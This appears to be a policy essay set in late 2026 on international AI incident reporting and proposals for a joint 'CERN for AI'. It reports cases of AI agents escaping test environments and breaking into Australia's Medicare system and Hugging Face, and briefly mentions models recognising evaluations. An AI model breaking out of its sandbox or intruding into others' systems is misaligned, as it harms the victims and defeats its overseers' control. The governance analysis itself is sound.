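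The government planned to introduce a bill by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they support compulsory reporting, according to the Romanian news report *Inteligența artificială a accesat fără autorizație un sistem guvernamental*. Britain is considering a similar law, as Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes.

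The case only moderately supports the premise that no country can manage AI risks alone. Australia could have fixed the flaw, watched its own server and checked its inbox more often without anyone's help. It can probably also make large companies report to it, because they want to do business there.

Australia could not see OpenAI's internal records, which showed that the intruder was an AI agent on a research task. An Australian analyst who noticed the break-in might have seen an intruder without knowing whether it came from a company's failed experiment or an attack by a foreign state. Governments respond very differently to the two.

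Smaller countries have less power to demand answers. Moldova could pass the same law as Australia, but a company might decide that the Moldovan market isn't worth the trouble. Companies could also reasonably complain if 50 countries each set their own deadline and definition of an incident. A common form and deadline would help both governments and companies, and each country could still write its own law. Bucknall and colleagues would call this coordination, which requires much less of governments than a joint agency would.

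### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software for developers around the world. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably been responsible, according to OpenAI's August technical report. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, according to *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a guide by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore.

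The direct victim, Hugging Face, is also an American company, so this attack is weaker evidence that AI harm crosses borders than the Medicare breach is, although many Hugging Face users are in other countries. The public learned who was responsible 10 days after the attack began, compared with more than three months in the Medicare case. An important difference is that Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own.

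The Medicare breach came about three weeks before the Hugging Face attack in July. If OpenAI had spotted the breach at once, it could have used those weeks to tighten its tests, and the attack might not have happened.

After 21 July, every government had reason to ask OpenAI whether its agents had entered other systems. OpenAI knew the answer for Australia by 12 August. If governments had been entitled to ask and developers obliged to answer, the Medicare breach could have come to light about a month earlier. Such an arrangement would work even when the victim has not noticed a breach, which is when an ordinary reporting duty depends most on the developer's goodwill.

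Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, revealed that their models had hacked other organizations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

### What governments agreed in late 2026

Between September and November 2026, governments announced six arrangements that deal with AI incidents or AI security. The table shows their status in late November.

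| Arrangement | Members | Duties | Information to share | Enforcement | In operation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel, September | United States and China | Set up a way to notify each other | Serious AI incidents, with no published definition | None announced | Not by mid-November |
| US–China "joint guardrails", November | United States and China | No details published | No details published | No details published | No |
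| UK–Canada partnership, renewed in October | United Kingdom and Canada | Work on compatible standards and exchange expertise | Sensitive reports, new risks, testing methods | None announced | Partly: it extends a 2024 partnership |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission | None that bind | Serious safety incidents, if governments act on it | None | No, it is an appeal |
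| Paris Call, 9 November | Six governments and ten companies on an early list | Common framework for evaluations; developers accept outside tests and must be able to interrupt their models | Early warnings, serious incidents, test results that are not sensitive | No sanctions in the French announcement | No timetable in the French announcement |
| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November | United States and nine partners | Protect sensitive technology and infrastructure | Left open | Each country's own policies | Working groups proposed |

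None of the six documents would have put OpenAI and the Australian government under the same reporting duty. Australia signed the Call for Control and OpenAI signed the Paris Call, but neither signed both. Australia and the United States both signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is mostly about keeping technology away from hostile countries.

#### The United States and China

The US and China agreed on the channel during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. According to VOA, it is meant to stop an AI incident or a misunderstanding from turning into a national security crisis. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes China's statement on the summit as one page long and light on details. Until the channel is working, the two sides mostly rely on senior officials contacting each other directly.

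Suppose an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital network during a test. Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack and prepare to retaliate. A quick message from the US government could calm them, but only if US officials knew what had happened and Chinese officials believed them. Both conditions are hard to meet. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find out what its agent had done, so for most of the summer the US government might have had nothing accurate to tell anyone. A channel between governments therefore needs a rule requiring companies to report incidents.

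Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Nobody has said what they will contain, when the two sides will negotiate them or how they will apply, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports the only specific commitment. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither side has explained how it would check the other's compliance. The commitment would not cover a case like the Medicare one, where the agent was doing civilian research.

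#### Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada had already planned closer work between their AI safety institutes in a 2024 agreement (Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*). The new text, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer published, is more specific about how to share sensitive reports, which can go through Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The two countries will hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, though these depend on getting access to American models.

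Using an existing secure channel is sensible because nobody has to build one or learn to trust it. This arrangement is the least ambitious of the six and probably the most likely to produce results soon. Its weakness is that intelligence agencies can pass on only what they know. Australia belongs to Five Eyes, but its signals agency heard about the Medicare breach on 15 September from another Australian agency.

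#### The Call for Control

Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control at the UN General Assembly. Its signatories include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They ask companies for compulsory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They also ask UN members to explore a new international institution, which the Norwegian prime minister compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (News, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026).

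Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained his decision to sign with almost the same argument as the one for pooling. He wrote that effective safeguards will require international cooperation because the risks cross borders.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and does not define the capability thresholds it mentions. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list in September. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the initiative, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), but he cannot make members act on it.

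Albanese's signature illustrates how far the Call is from a working system. Finland published the text, which includes a request for shared incident reporting, two days after his office learned about the Medicare breach and three days before he made the breach public. He did nothing improper, because the Call doesn't require anyone to report anything.

#### The Paris Call

The Paris Call is the only one of the six that companies signed, so it is the most relevant to incidents like the Medicare one. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) reports that the Canadian prime minister's office listed six governments and ten companies as signatories. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom are not on that list, although they took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar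 la seguridad* (2026). The text is open to new signatures, so they may have joined later.

The signatories promised to share information about cyber incidents and possible loss of control over an AI system. ABC Color reports two other promises relevant to cross-border harm.

- Governments plan to open secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers. An OpenAI employee who knew about the Medicare breach in August and thought the company was too slow could have used one.
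- Policymakers will clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. The Medicare breach was too small to count, but a victim of a serious incident would otherwise have to work out which country's courts could hear the case.

French president Emmanuel Macron said that the meeting had secured commitments "from everyone", according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). That overstates the support, since Bessent took part but his government didn't sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta didn't sign either, and that it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews (2026).

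Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, asked for more exchange between countries on assessing risks but also stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. Incident reporting could work this way too, since two countries can supervise companies differently and still agree on what a warning should contain.

#### The San Francisco Declaration

The San Francisco Declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supplies needed to build AI. The partners are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Anews reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign soon afterwards.

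The signatories want to set up working groups on five subjects, including supply chains and "SI security and resilience", according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The resilience group could choose to take up incident reporting. The signatories have promised to cooperate in enforcing their own policies on sensitive technology, so each government still decides what to forbid.

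### Excluding rivals

China objected to the San Francisco Declaration. VOA reports that Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed ideological dividing lines and closed, exclusive groups. When Pax Silica began in December 2025, the State Department said it was not meant to isolate any one country. The declaration does not name China or put direct new limits on it, as Sky News Arabia notes, but the declaration clearly aims to reduce reliance on Chinese supplies.

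The United States argues that some technology is too dangerous to let a rival have. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) quotes the signatories as referring to technologies whose theft or illicit transfer "would confer a meaningful military or intelligence advantage" on hostile actors. Bessent also argues that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. The day after the signing, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centers that Chinese users can rent.

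This is a good reason to keep China out of an agreement on chips, but a much weaker reason to keep it out of incident reporting, because a warning usually needs to contain little about how the model works. OpenAI's email to Services Australia was mostly about a flaw in an Australian server. Australia would have had a strong interest in keeping the flaw secret from everyone, including Beijing, until engineers had repaired it. Afterwards, a short notice that an agent on a research task had broken into a government system would have revealed very little.

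Some incident reports would show rivals how capable a country's AI models had become, such as a report that an American AI agent had broken into a well-protected military network. Governments will keep quiet about cases like that under any arrangement, so a shared reporting system will work best for incidents of medium importance.

The Trump administration seems to accept the difference, since it is limiting China's access to chips while negotiating an incident channel with China. Mao's objection applies to that channel too, because it has only two members. If an American AI agent caused trouble in China, Australia would have no right to hear about it, even if the same agent had also been in Australian systems.

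### The scientists' letter

In October 2026 about 400 scientists signed a letter asking for an international body on AI and a registry of AI incidents. Critics replied that the incidents were engineering failures, which companies should fix as they would any other product defect.

The critics are right that OpenAI did not keep its agent within limits, that the Australian portal had a flaw, and that an agency checked an important inbox only once a day. Engineers and managers can fix all three problems without a treaty.

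But their reply barely weakens the case for a registry. Plane crashes are often engineering failures, and countries exchange accident reports because another airline may be flying with the same faulty part. A list of AI incidents would be of little use if they had nothing in common, but in both the Medicare and Hugging Face cases an OpenAI agent left a test and entered someone else's system. A registry that listed the first case within days could have warned developers and website owners before the second, though only if OpenAI had noticed the first in time.

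The reply is a stronger argument against the request for an international body. Companies and national offices could run a registry with an agreed form and a small staff, much as security researchers keep shared lists of software flaws. A body that could inspect developers or stop a release would need a different justification, such as evidence that companies had hidden serious incidents or ignored warnings. OpenAI told Australia late and badly, but it found the breach itself and reported it before any law required it to.

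## Proposals for a joint laboratory

A joint laboratory would use people, money and computers from several countries to study why AI models misbehave and how to prevent it. A registry of AI incidents would show governments what had gone wrong, but they would still need this research. Nobody has built such a laboratory, so only the proposed designs can be judged, and they differ so much that a good argument for one may not apply to another.

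### What "CERN for AI" means

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, first publicly suggested a "CERN for AI" in 2017, according to GCSP, a security policy center in Geneva. The Simon Institute, a think tank also in Geneva, has since catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the name. Their aims vary widely, but three kinds of laboratory matter most for safety.

- A **safety research center** would study models that other organizations build.
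- A **European developer** would build its own general-purpose models, so that Europe depends less on American companies.
- A **merged project** would bring the leading companies' separate efforts together and eventually replace them at the frontier.

Other proposals use the name "CERN for AI" more loosely. CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers, has promoted the idea since 2018, and its *CERN for AI* proposes large, publicly owned and operated computers. Advisers to the European Commission proposed EDIRAS, an institute with sites across the continent that would help scientists use AI. According to Science|Business, one of the advisers, Nicole Grobert, argued that a single building would be outdated now that people work from home. She may be right, but an institute spread across many sites is an odd thing to compare to CERN, which exists because physicists need to share one enormous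 machine.

Each kind of laboratory would affect safety differently. A research center could help every developer that used its results. A European developer might make Europe richer and more independent while adding another competitor to the AI race. A merged project could end much of that race, but only if American companies joined.

### A center for safety research

The simplest design is a laboratory that studies AI without trying to build the best models. Governments would pay for the staff and computers. Researchers would look for ways to make models reliable, test new ones for dangerous abilities, and publish their findings unless the findings were dangerous. The laboratory would still need a lot of computing power, because some problems appear only in large models. But it wouldn't have to get ahead of other developers or sell anything, which makes it the easiest kind of laboratory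 for rival countries to share.

A joint laboratory's main weakness is that companies own the models it most needs to study. Chatham House argues that a CERN-like body would need structured access to companies' frontier models, meaning that researchers could examine a model without getting a copy of it. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, writes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that researchers who study what happens inside models either work at a company with an advanced model or use freely available models that are somewhat behind. He suggests letting outside scientists study the best models through a specially designed interface, in person at a secure site, or both.

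Suppose a researcher in Seoul has a method for detecting when a model is lying. Through the interface, she could send the model questions and record which internal signals become active, while the weights stayed on the company's computers. She could then test whether her method works on the newest model as well as on an older one. Without this access, the center would risk producing methods for models that nobody uses any more.

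A company or its government can also withdraw access. The White House's request that OpenAI and Anthropic hold new models back from British testers would have affected an international center just as much. A treaty that included the United States could guarantee access. Without one, the center would depend on the same voluntary arrangements as Britain's institute.

A joint laboratory could weaken safety work elsewhere by hiring away researchers. If it hired 200 researchers and 150 of them came from companies' safety teams, the world would gain only 50 safety researchers, and the companies would have 150 fewer people checking their products. The public would at least see more of the results. Temporary posts could reduce the loss, since a researcher who returned to a developer after two years at the laboratory would bring its methods with her.

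### Two detailed designs

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has the most detailed plan for a European developer. Juijn, Pataki and colleagues made the case for it in *CERN for AI*, and Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) turned it into a blueprint in *Building CERN for AI* after five months of research. They call the blueprint a starting point rather than a definitive solution. Brundage, who has sketched a merged project, is also unsure that his plan is the right one.

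| | CFG's European laboratory | Brundage's coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Early members | EU countries, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, with partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada | Companies and the United States, with the other Five Eyes countries, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and some kind of EU partnership |
| Budget | €30–35 billion over the first three years | None given |
| Computing power | One to five computing sites, separate from the main research site | Growing shares of the members' own computing power |
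| Votes | Partly weighted by contribution, with a supermajority for major decisions | Not settled, but wider agreement for riskier decisions |
| Security | Two tiers, with stricter rules for sensitive programs | The highest level, before the partners build more powerful AI together |
| Rights to results | Open, licensed or kept in-house, depending on the danger | Benefits for the whole world, but commercial rights not settled |

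### How the European laboratory would work

Petropoulos and colleagues base much of their design for a European laboratory on ARPA, the American defense research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. ARPA gives talented program directors a lot of money and freedom, and accepts that most of their projects will fail. At the European laboratory, a new director would spend three months defending a plan before independent experts. An approved program would then run for five to seven years. The laboratory could be a success even if only about 10% of its programs reached their goals, as long as those few were important enough.

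Some programs would pay researchers at universities and companies, and others would use in-house teams. For example, universities in Lisbon and Warsaw could work on getting models to make fewer false statements. A team building AI to defend computer networks would probably work in-house under strict security, because criminals could use the same system to attack networks.

This division also helps with a political problem, which is that every country that pays will want some of the money spent at home. Outside programs can satisfy those countries, so the laboratory could put its main site wherever it would work best. ITER's members had to divide the work of building a single machine, which is much harder.

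#### Who would decide

Politicians from the member countries would sit on the laboratory's board. They would appoint the executive director, admit new members and approve major decisions about building and releasing models. Two groups of independent experts would advise them, and companies would have no vote. The executive director would run everything else, because Petropoulos and colleagues worry that governments would otherwise steer money toward their own industries.

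The proposals don't give an exact voting formula, though the formula affects which countries can block a decision. Suppose Germany pays 25% of the budget, France 20%, Italy 15% and five smaller countries 8% each, and a major decision needs two thirds of the votes. If votes were proportional to contributions, Germany and France would have 45% and could block a decision together. If each country had one vote, they would have 25% and could not. If half the votes were proportional to contributions and half were split equally among members, they would have 35%, just enough to block.

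Requiring a supermajority to approve a release makes the laboratory more careful, but requiring one to stop a release makes it more reckless.

Political boards can also be slow, and a dangerous discovery may need a response within days. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that members agree in advance on triggers and the responses to them. For instance, security could tighten automatically if a model passed a set level of skill in synthetic biology. This is sensible for dangers that the members foresee, but the response to an unexpected one would still have to wait for the board.

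#### What it would do for safety

At least 25% of the laboratory's resources would go to foundational research, including how to understand what happens inside models and how to guarantee that their outputs stay within limits. With a budget of €30 billion, that would be at least €7.5 billion, more than 200 times the funding of the Alignment Project. Even if the laboratory did little else for safety, it would greatly increase public funding for this kind of work.

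Not all foundational research is safety research in the strict sense. For example, more reliable reasoning makes a model safer for a hospital to use, but also more powerful. Up to three quarters of the resources would go to larger models, applications and hardware. CFG wants the laboratory to eventually be able to advance the most powerful AI in the world, so it is asking governments to deliberately accept a good deal of capability spillover.

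Petropoulos and colleagues propose three ways for the laboratory to release a model. It would publish its early models for anyone to use. If a model was too dangerous to publish, approved companies could get the weights in return for funding. In the most dangerous cases, the laboratory would keep the weights and let customers use the model only through its own service.

These stages are a reasonable answer to the theft and misuse of models, but they create a conflict of interest. Petropoulos and colleagues expect that selling access to the most restricted models could bring in more money than the research programs cost. The members would then profit from building the models they consider most dangerous, and the experts who advise on releases would need enough independence to oppose one.

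### Would it always be behind?

Juijn and colleagues reported in 2024 that the EU's eight public supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips in total, many of them older. Microsoft was aiming for the equivalent of 1.8 million by the end of that year. After adjusting for chip quality, the researchers estimated the difference at roughly a hundredfold.

A new laboratory would also have to catch up with leaders whose computing power keeps growing. According to Juijn and colleagues, the largest training run of 2023 used about 10 billion times as many operations as the largest of 2010, which means almost sixfold growth each year. If that growth continued and the laboratory took three years to match the leaders' current computing power, they would have about 200 times as much as the laboratory when it opened. Even if the leaders only doubled their computing power each year, they would have eight times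 as much.

CFG's budget of €10 billion to €12 billion a year would not close such a gap quickly. It is less than a fifth of the $80 billion that Microsoft planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025 alone. Petropoulos and colleagues reply that money isn't the only thing that matters. They point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that did well with relatively few resources, and argue that newer training methods give latecomers a better chance. DeepSeek is a fair example of getting close to the frontier cheaply, but it's weaker evidence that a public body could do so, because DeepSeek is a private company and could hire and buy as it liked.

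The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* lists losing the competition for talent and finishing the infrastructure late among the likely pitfalls, and calls late infrastructure a chronic EU problem. It proposes hiring people who have already built large AI clusters, and starting with a few famous scientists who will attract others. Britain's AI Safety Institute took the latter approach when it hired Geoffrey Irving, a prominent AI researcher.

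Europe has people to recruit. According to Juijn and colleagues, it produces 12% of the top undergraduates in AI, compared with 18% for the United States, but only 71% of the AI researchers who went to graduate school in Europe still work there. A laboratory that pays well might bring back some of those who left. It might also hire from European universities or from Mistral, the French developer, in which case Europe would gain much less.

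How much being behind matters depends on the goal. A hospital may prefer a reliable model to the most powerful one, and researchers can learn a lot from a model that is a year or two old. But a European laboratory can't make an American or Chinese company slow down or adopt a safer method. It could set an example, as CFG hopes, if its methods turned out to be cheap as well as safe.

### What the EU has done so far

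Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council to pool resources in a way "similar to the approach taken with CERN", but the Commission has mostly added to existing programs. Its AI Factories give start-ups and scientists access to public supercomputers, but no single factory could spend more than €400 million on computing. Petropoulos and colleagues calculated that this would buy about 5,000 of the best chips available in early 2025, when OpenAI was already building clusters of more than 100,000.

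In October 2025 the European Commission announced a Frontier AI Initiative to bring Europe's leading AI developers and researchers together. This is the closest thing the EU has to a CERN for AI. But helping existing developers work together takes much less money and agreement than founding a laboratory with its own staff, and it doesn't settle who would control a dangerous model.

In Science|Business, board members of CAIRNE (formerly CLAIRE), who are among the idea's oldest supporters, accused the Commission of "playing with words" and said its initiatives fell far short of what was needed.

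The Commission's version is also narrower than CFG's. A spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the initiative was normally for EU countries, and that the reference to CERN was symbolic and did not imply a role for Switzerland. Switzerland hosts CERN and has one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Excluding it would make the project easier to run under EU law, but would also leave the project without useful chips and researchers.

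### A coalition of companies and countries

Brundage starts from the leading companies instead of trying to catch up with them. His plan has four steps, which would overlap in practice.

1. The members design chips and data centers that even the most capable states would struggle to break into. Companies could share a site, its power supply and its guards while keeping their own chips.
2. They work on safety together. Companies test each other's models and agree on rules for when it is safe to build a more powerful one.
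3. They combine computing power, engineers and secret methods to build AI that is far more capable than people.
4. They spread the benefits, for example by giving every country remote access to the best model and releasing weaker versions.

The order of the steps is the best part of the plan. If the partners pooled their secrets before they could protect them, one theft would give a thief everything. This order also lets them stop after the second step and still have done something useful. But nothing makes the companies wait for the first step, and they have kept building more powerful models while it remains undone, so there is less time left for security and safety than when Brundage wrote.

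He suggests starting with one company giving 1% of its computing power, a second company matching it, the first raising its share to 3%, and so on, so that no company has to take a large risk at once. He would combine this with conditional promises, which take effect only when enough others have made them. For example, ten companies could each promise 5% of their computing power if at least six sign. If only three did, none would owe anything.

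This proposal deals well with the fear of going first but does less about the fear of being cheated later, because a company can hand over 5% of its chips and still withhold its best ideas.

#### Power in one place

A single project far ahead of all others would have great power over everyone else. Brundage agrees that a badly designed coalition could make this danger worse. He proposes keeping the technology in one place but spreading control over it among many people. Electricity companies work somewhat like this, since a local monopoly owns the wires but the government makes it serve everyone. He suggests consulting the public on how much risk to take, and leaving some decisions to people chosen at random, who would have no company or country to favor.

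Formal control may not be enough. Suppose 20 countries vote to keep a model away from all armed forces, but the computers are in Texas. The US government could take over the building, and the other 19 could do little to stop it. Brundage's project could put its data centers in several countries, which would make a takeover harder but would also create more sites to guard.

He also expects the US National Security Agency to test the defenses regularly, though he worries that the security services could capture the project, or appear to have captured it. Other members would want their own testers. He is unsure what to do about military uses and admits that this is one of the hardest parts.

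#### Theft

Merging several developers removes the danger that the least careful one lets a model escape. In the earlier example, four separate developers had a 0.776 chance of containing every model, so a single merged project would do better even if its chance were only 0.90. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of merging, because a successful thief would get the combined knowledge of all four.

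Brundage suggests dividing the secrets, so that a team working on one training method doesn't know about the others and a leaker can reveal only some of them. But this means fewer people can see what the whole project is doing, which makes the project harder for outsiders to trust, so he wants to test the idea before relying on it.

#### Rivals outside

A coalition that is 12 months ahead of everyone else can spend up to about 12 months on safety before somebody overtakes it. This is the main safety argument for pooling the members' strength. But the coalition would have to know how far ahead it was, and a rival has a strong incentive to hide its progress.

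The argument is much weaker if China stays outside, because a race between two bitter rivals can still be very dangerous. Brundage says that the question of China's involvement can't be put off for long, and hopes that a secure and open first step would make Chinese membership possible. But officials in Beijing might see the coalition as America and its allies pooling their chips to build superhuman AI.

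#### Who would own the results

Brundage leaves commercial rights open, which is a serious gap because a company with valuable secrets won't hand them over until it knows who may sell products based on them. American companies would probably also need special permission to cooperate so closely, since competition law has no exception for safety. He thinks the lack of a detailed plan is the biggest obstacle to the idea, but his own sketch lacks detail on these points.

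### A monopoly by treaty, or by shares

The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, would go further than Brundage's coalition. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its member states would ban such work everywhere else. They would fund MAGIC jointly and share the benefits. Companies could still build narrower systems, such as programs that read medical scans.

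A ban would remove the pressure to race, which remains under all the other designs. But members would need a way to detect secret projects, so MAGIC could not work without something like an inspection agency. The proposal does not address whether governments would agree to the ban. A country that distrusted the consortium would have to give up its own AI program in return for a vote in it.

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, has proposed another design for advanced AI, modeled on Intelsat, the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. Brundage also mentions Intelsat as a possible comparison. Countries set up Intelsat in 1964 and based members' votes on their investment. The American member, a company called Comsat, began with 61% of the votes. The United States no longer had a majority under the permanent rules that replaced the temporary founding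 rules in 1973.

The proposal is attractive because the United States might accept it. Washington would keep control at the start, when it has the most to lose, and other countries would get shares, access and a date for renegotiation. Those countries would be taking a bigger risk than Intelsat's members did, because an AI system might make the United States so powerful that it no longer needed to renegotiate, which no satellite could have done by 1973.

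Intelsat also failed to include the Soviet Union, which stayed out and founded its own organization, Intersputnik, in 1971. Having two satellite networks did no great harm, but two rival projects to build superhuman AI would race each other.

### China's organization and the middle powers

In Shanghai in July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with provisional headquarters in the city. It would be a forum where governments coordinate rules and help developing countries use AI, rather than a laboratory. Such help may be more useful to a country with few chips and no AI developers than a seat on the board of a distant research center.

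The organization's effect on safety would depend on whether its members test models or only share them. If Chinese developers gave members' testers early access, the organization could fill the gap left by China's absence from the Network. If it mainly spread Chinese models and standards, the United States would treat it as a competitor. Either way, a country such as Singapore or Kenya could belong to both the organization and the Network, and pass on warnings that the United States and China would not send each other.

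Middle powers could also pool their testing facilities. Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, for example, could share one secure site. Each might struggle to hire more than ten people who can test whether a model can attack power stations. Together they could have a team of 50, with specialists in several kinds of attack. The site would need computers to run models but not to train them, so it would cost a small fraction of CFG's €30 billion.

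Five large markets acting together would also have more bargaining power, since they could make early access to a model a condition of doing business, though the American government could still tell a company to delay that access.

The five countries could share the laboratory's building and security but have two teams test each model separately, so that one team's mistakes would not mislead all five. Britain and Canada could start with a small version under their existing partnership.

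### Research first or enforcement first

Kevin Frazier, an American law professor, thinks governments should set up an international research body before they write international rules. In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulations*, he argues that such a body has the best chance of detecting AI's risks and identifying its benefits. He observes that American lawmakers put innovation first and reducing risk second. In *Kevin Frazier on Prioritizing AI Research*, a podcast about the paper, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Patja (2024) discuss how new AI regulation still is.

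Doing research before setting limits makes practical sense, because a regulator who doesn't know what to measure will set limits that are too strict, too lax or irrelevant. Research is also easier to agree on, because a government that joins a study has not promised to stop doing anything.

Campaigners for binding limits on AI instead want governments to agree now on red lines, things no AI system or developer may do, and then create an agency to check compliance, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. They argue that the world mainly lacks enforcement and political will, and that more research will not supply either. A laboratory with no power over companies doesn't change what they gain by cutting corners. In the campaigners' view, the CERN for AI that politicians might fund is a European developer that trails the leading companies and does little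 for safety. They think a pause followed by a merger of the leading companies would help, but is very unlikely.

Recent incidents partly support the campaigners. OpenAI could have noticed the Medicare breach sooner and reported it faster without a scientific breakthrough. Where developers fail to apply methods they already have, a rule backed by a penalty would help more than a new laboratory.

Frazier's side can answer that inspectors need reliable tests. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but nobody has an equally reliable way to measure how dangerous an AI model is. In the Network's hacking tests, one model's score depended heavily on a single setting. If a red line banned models above a certain score, a developer could pass by choosing a setting that lowered the score, and an inspector might not know which setting was right. Models that recognize when they are being tested make the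 problem worse.

The campaigners can reply that a rule doesn't have to depend on such a measurement. Inspectors could check whether a developer keeps records of what its agents do, reports break-ins on time and can shut a system down. Inspectors could do most of this today. Other limits, such as a ban on training above a certain amount of computing power, would depend on verification methods that are still at an early stage.

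#### What the IAEA comparison leaves out

International rules sometimes come before the institutions that apply them, but not always. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, and its inspection body began work in 1997. But the IAEA opened in 1957, 11 years before countries signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which made its inspections much more important. At first, one of its main jobs was to help countries use nuclear energy peacefully. The agency already had staff and experience by the time the treaty required inspections.

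The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires IAEA inspections in countries that have given up nuclear weapons, but the five recognized nuclear powers accept them only voluntarily. An AI agency built on the same lines could inspect countries such as Norway closely and the United States and China hardly at all. The IAEA can report violations to the UN Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto.

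An AI agency could get around the Security Council veto if national regulators enforced its standards. A developer that failed an inspection could then lose the right to sell its model in Europe, India or Japan. This would put pressure on companies that sell to the public, but would do little about a secret military project.

If a catastrophe is possible within two or three years, a laboratory that takes three years to build will probably come too late. Treaties are also slow, and the United States has declined to sign texts much weaker than a treaty with red lines. A small research team could start work within months, and so could a few governments that agreed to inspect companies under existing laws.

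The two plans overlap most on verification. An inspection agency needs methods for checking a model without exposing the company's secrets, and so does any joint laboratory whose members don't trust each other. Brundage would like a new organization to work on this problem, among others, because skeptical outsiders must be able to confirm that a system is safe without making it easier to steal. Governments could pay for that research now without first choosing between a laboratory and an inspection agency.
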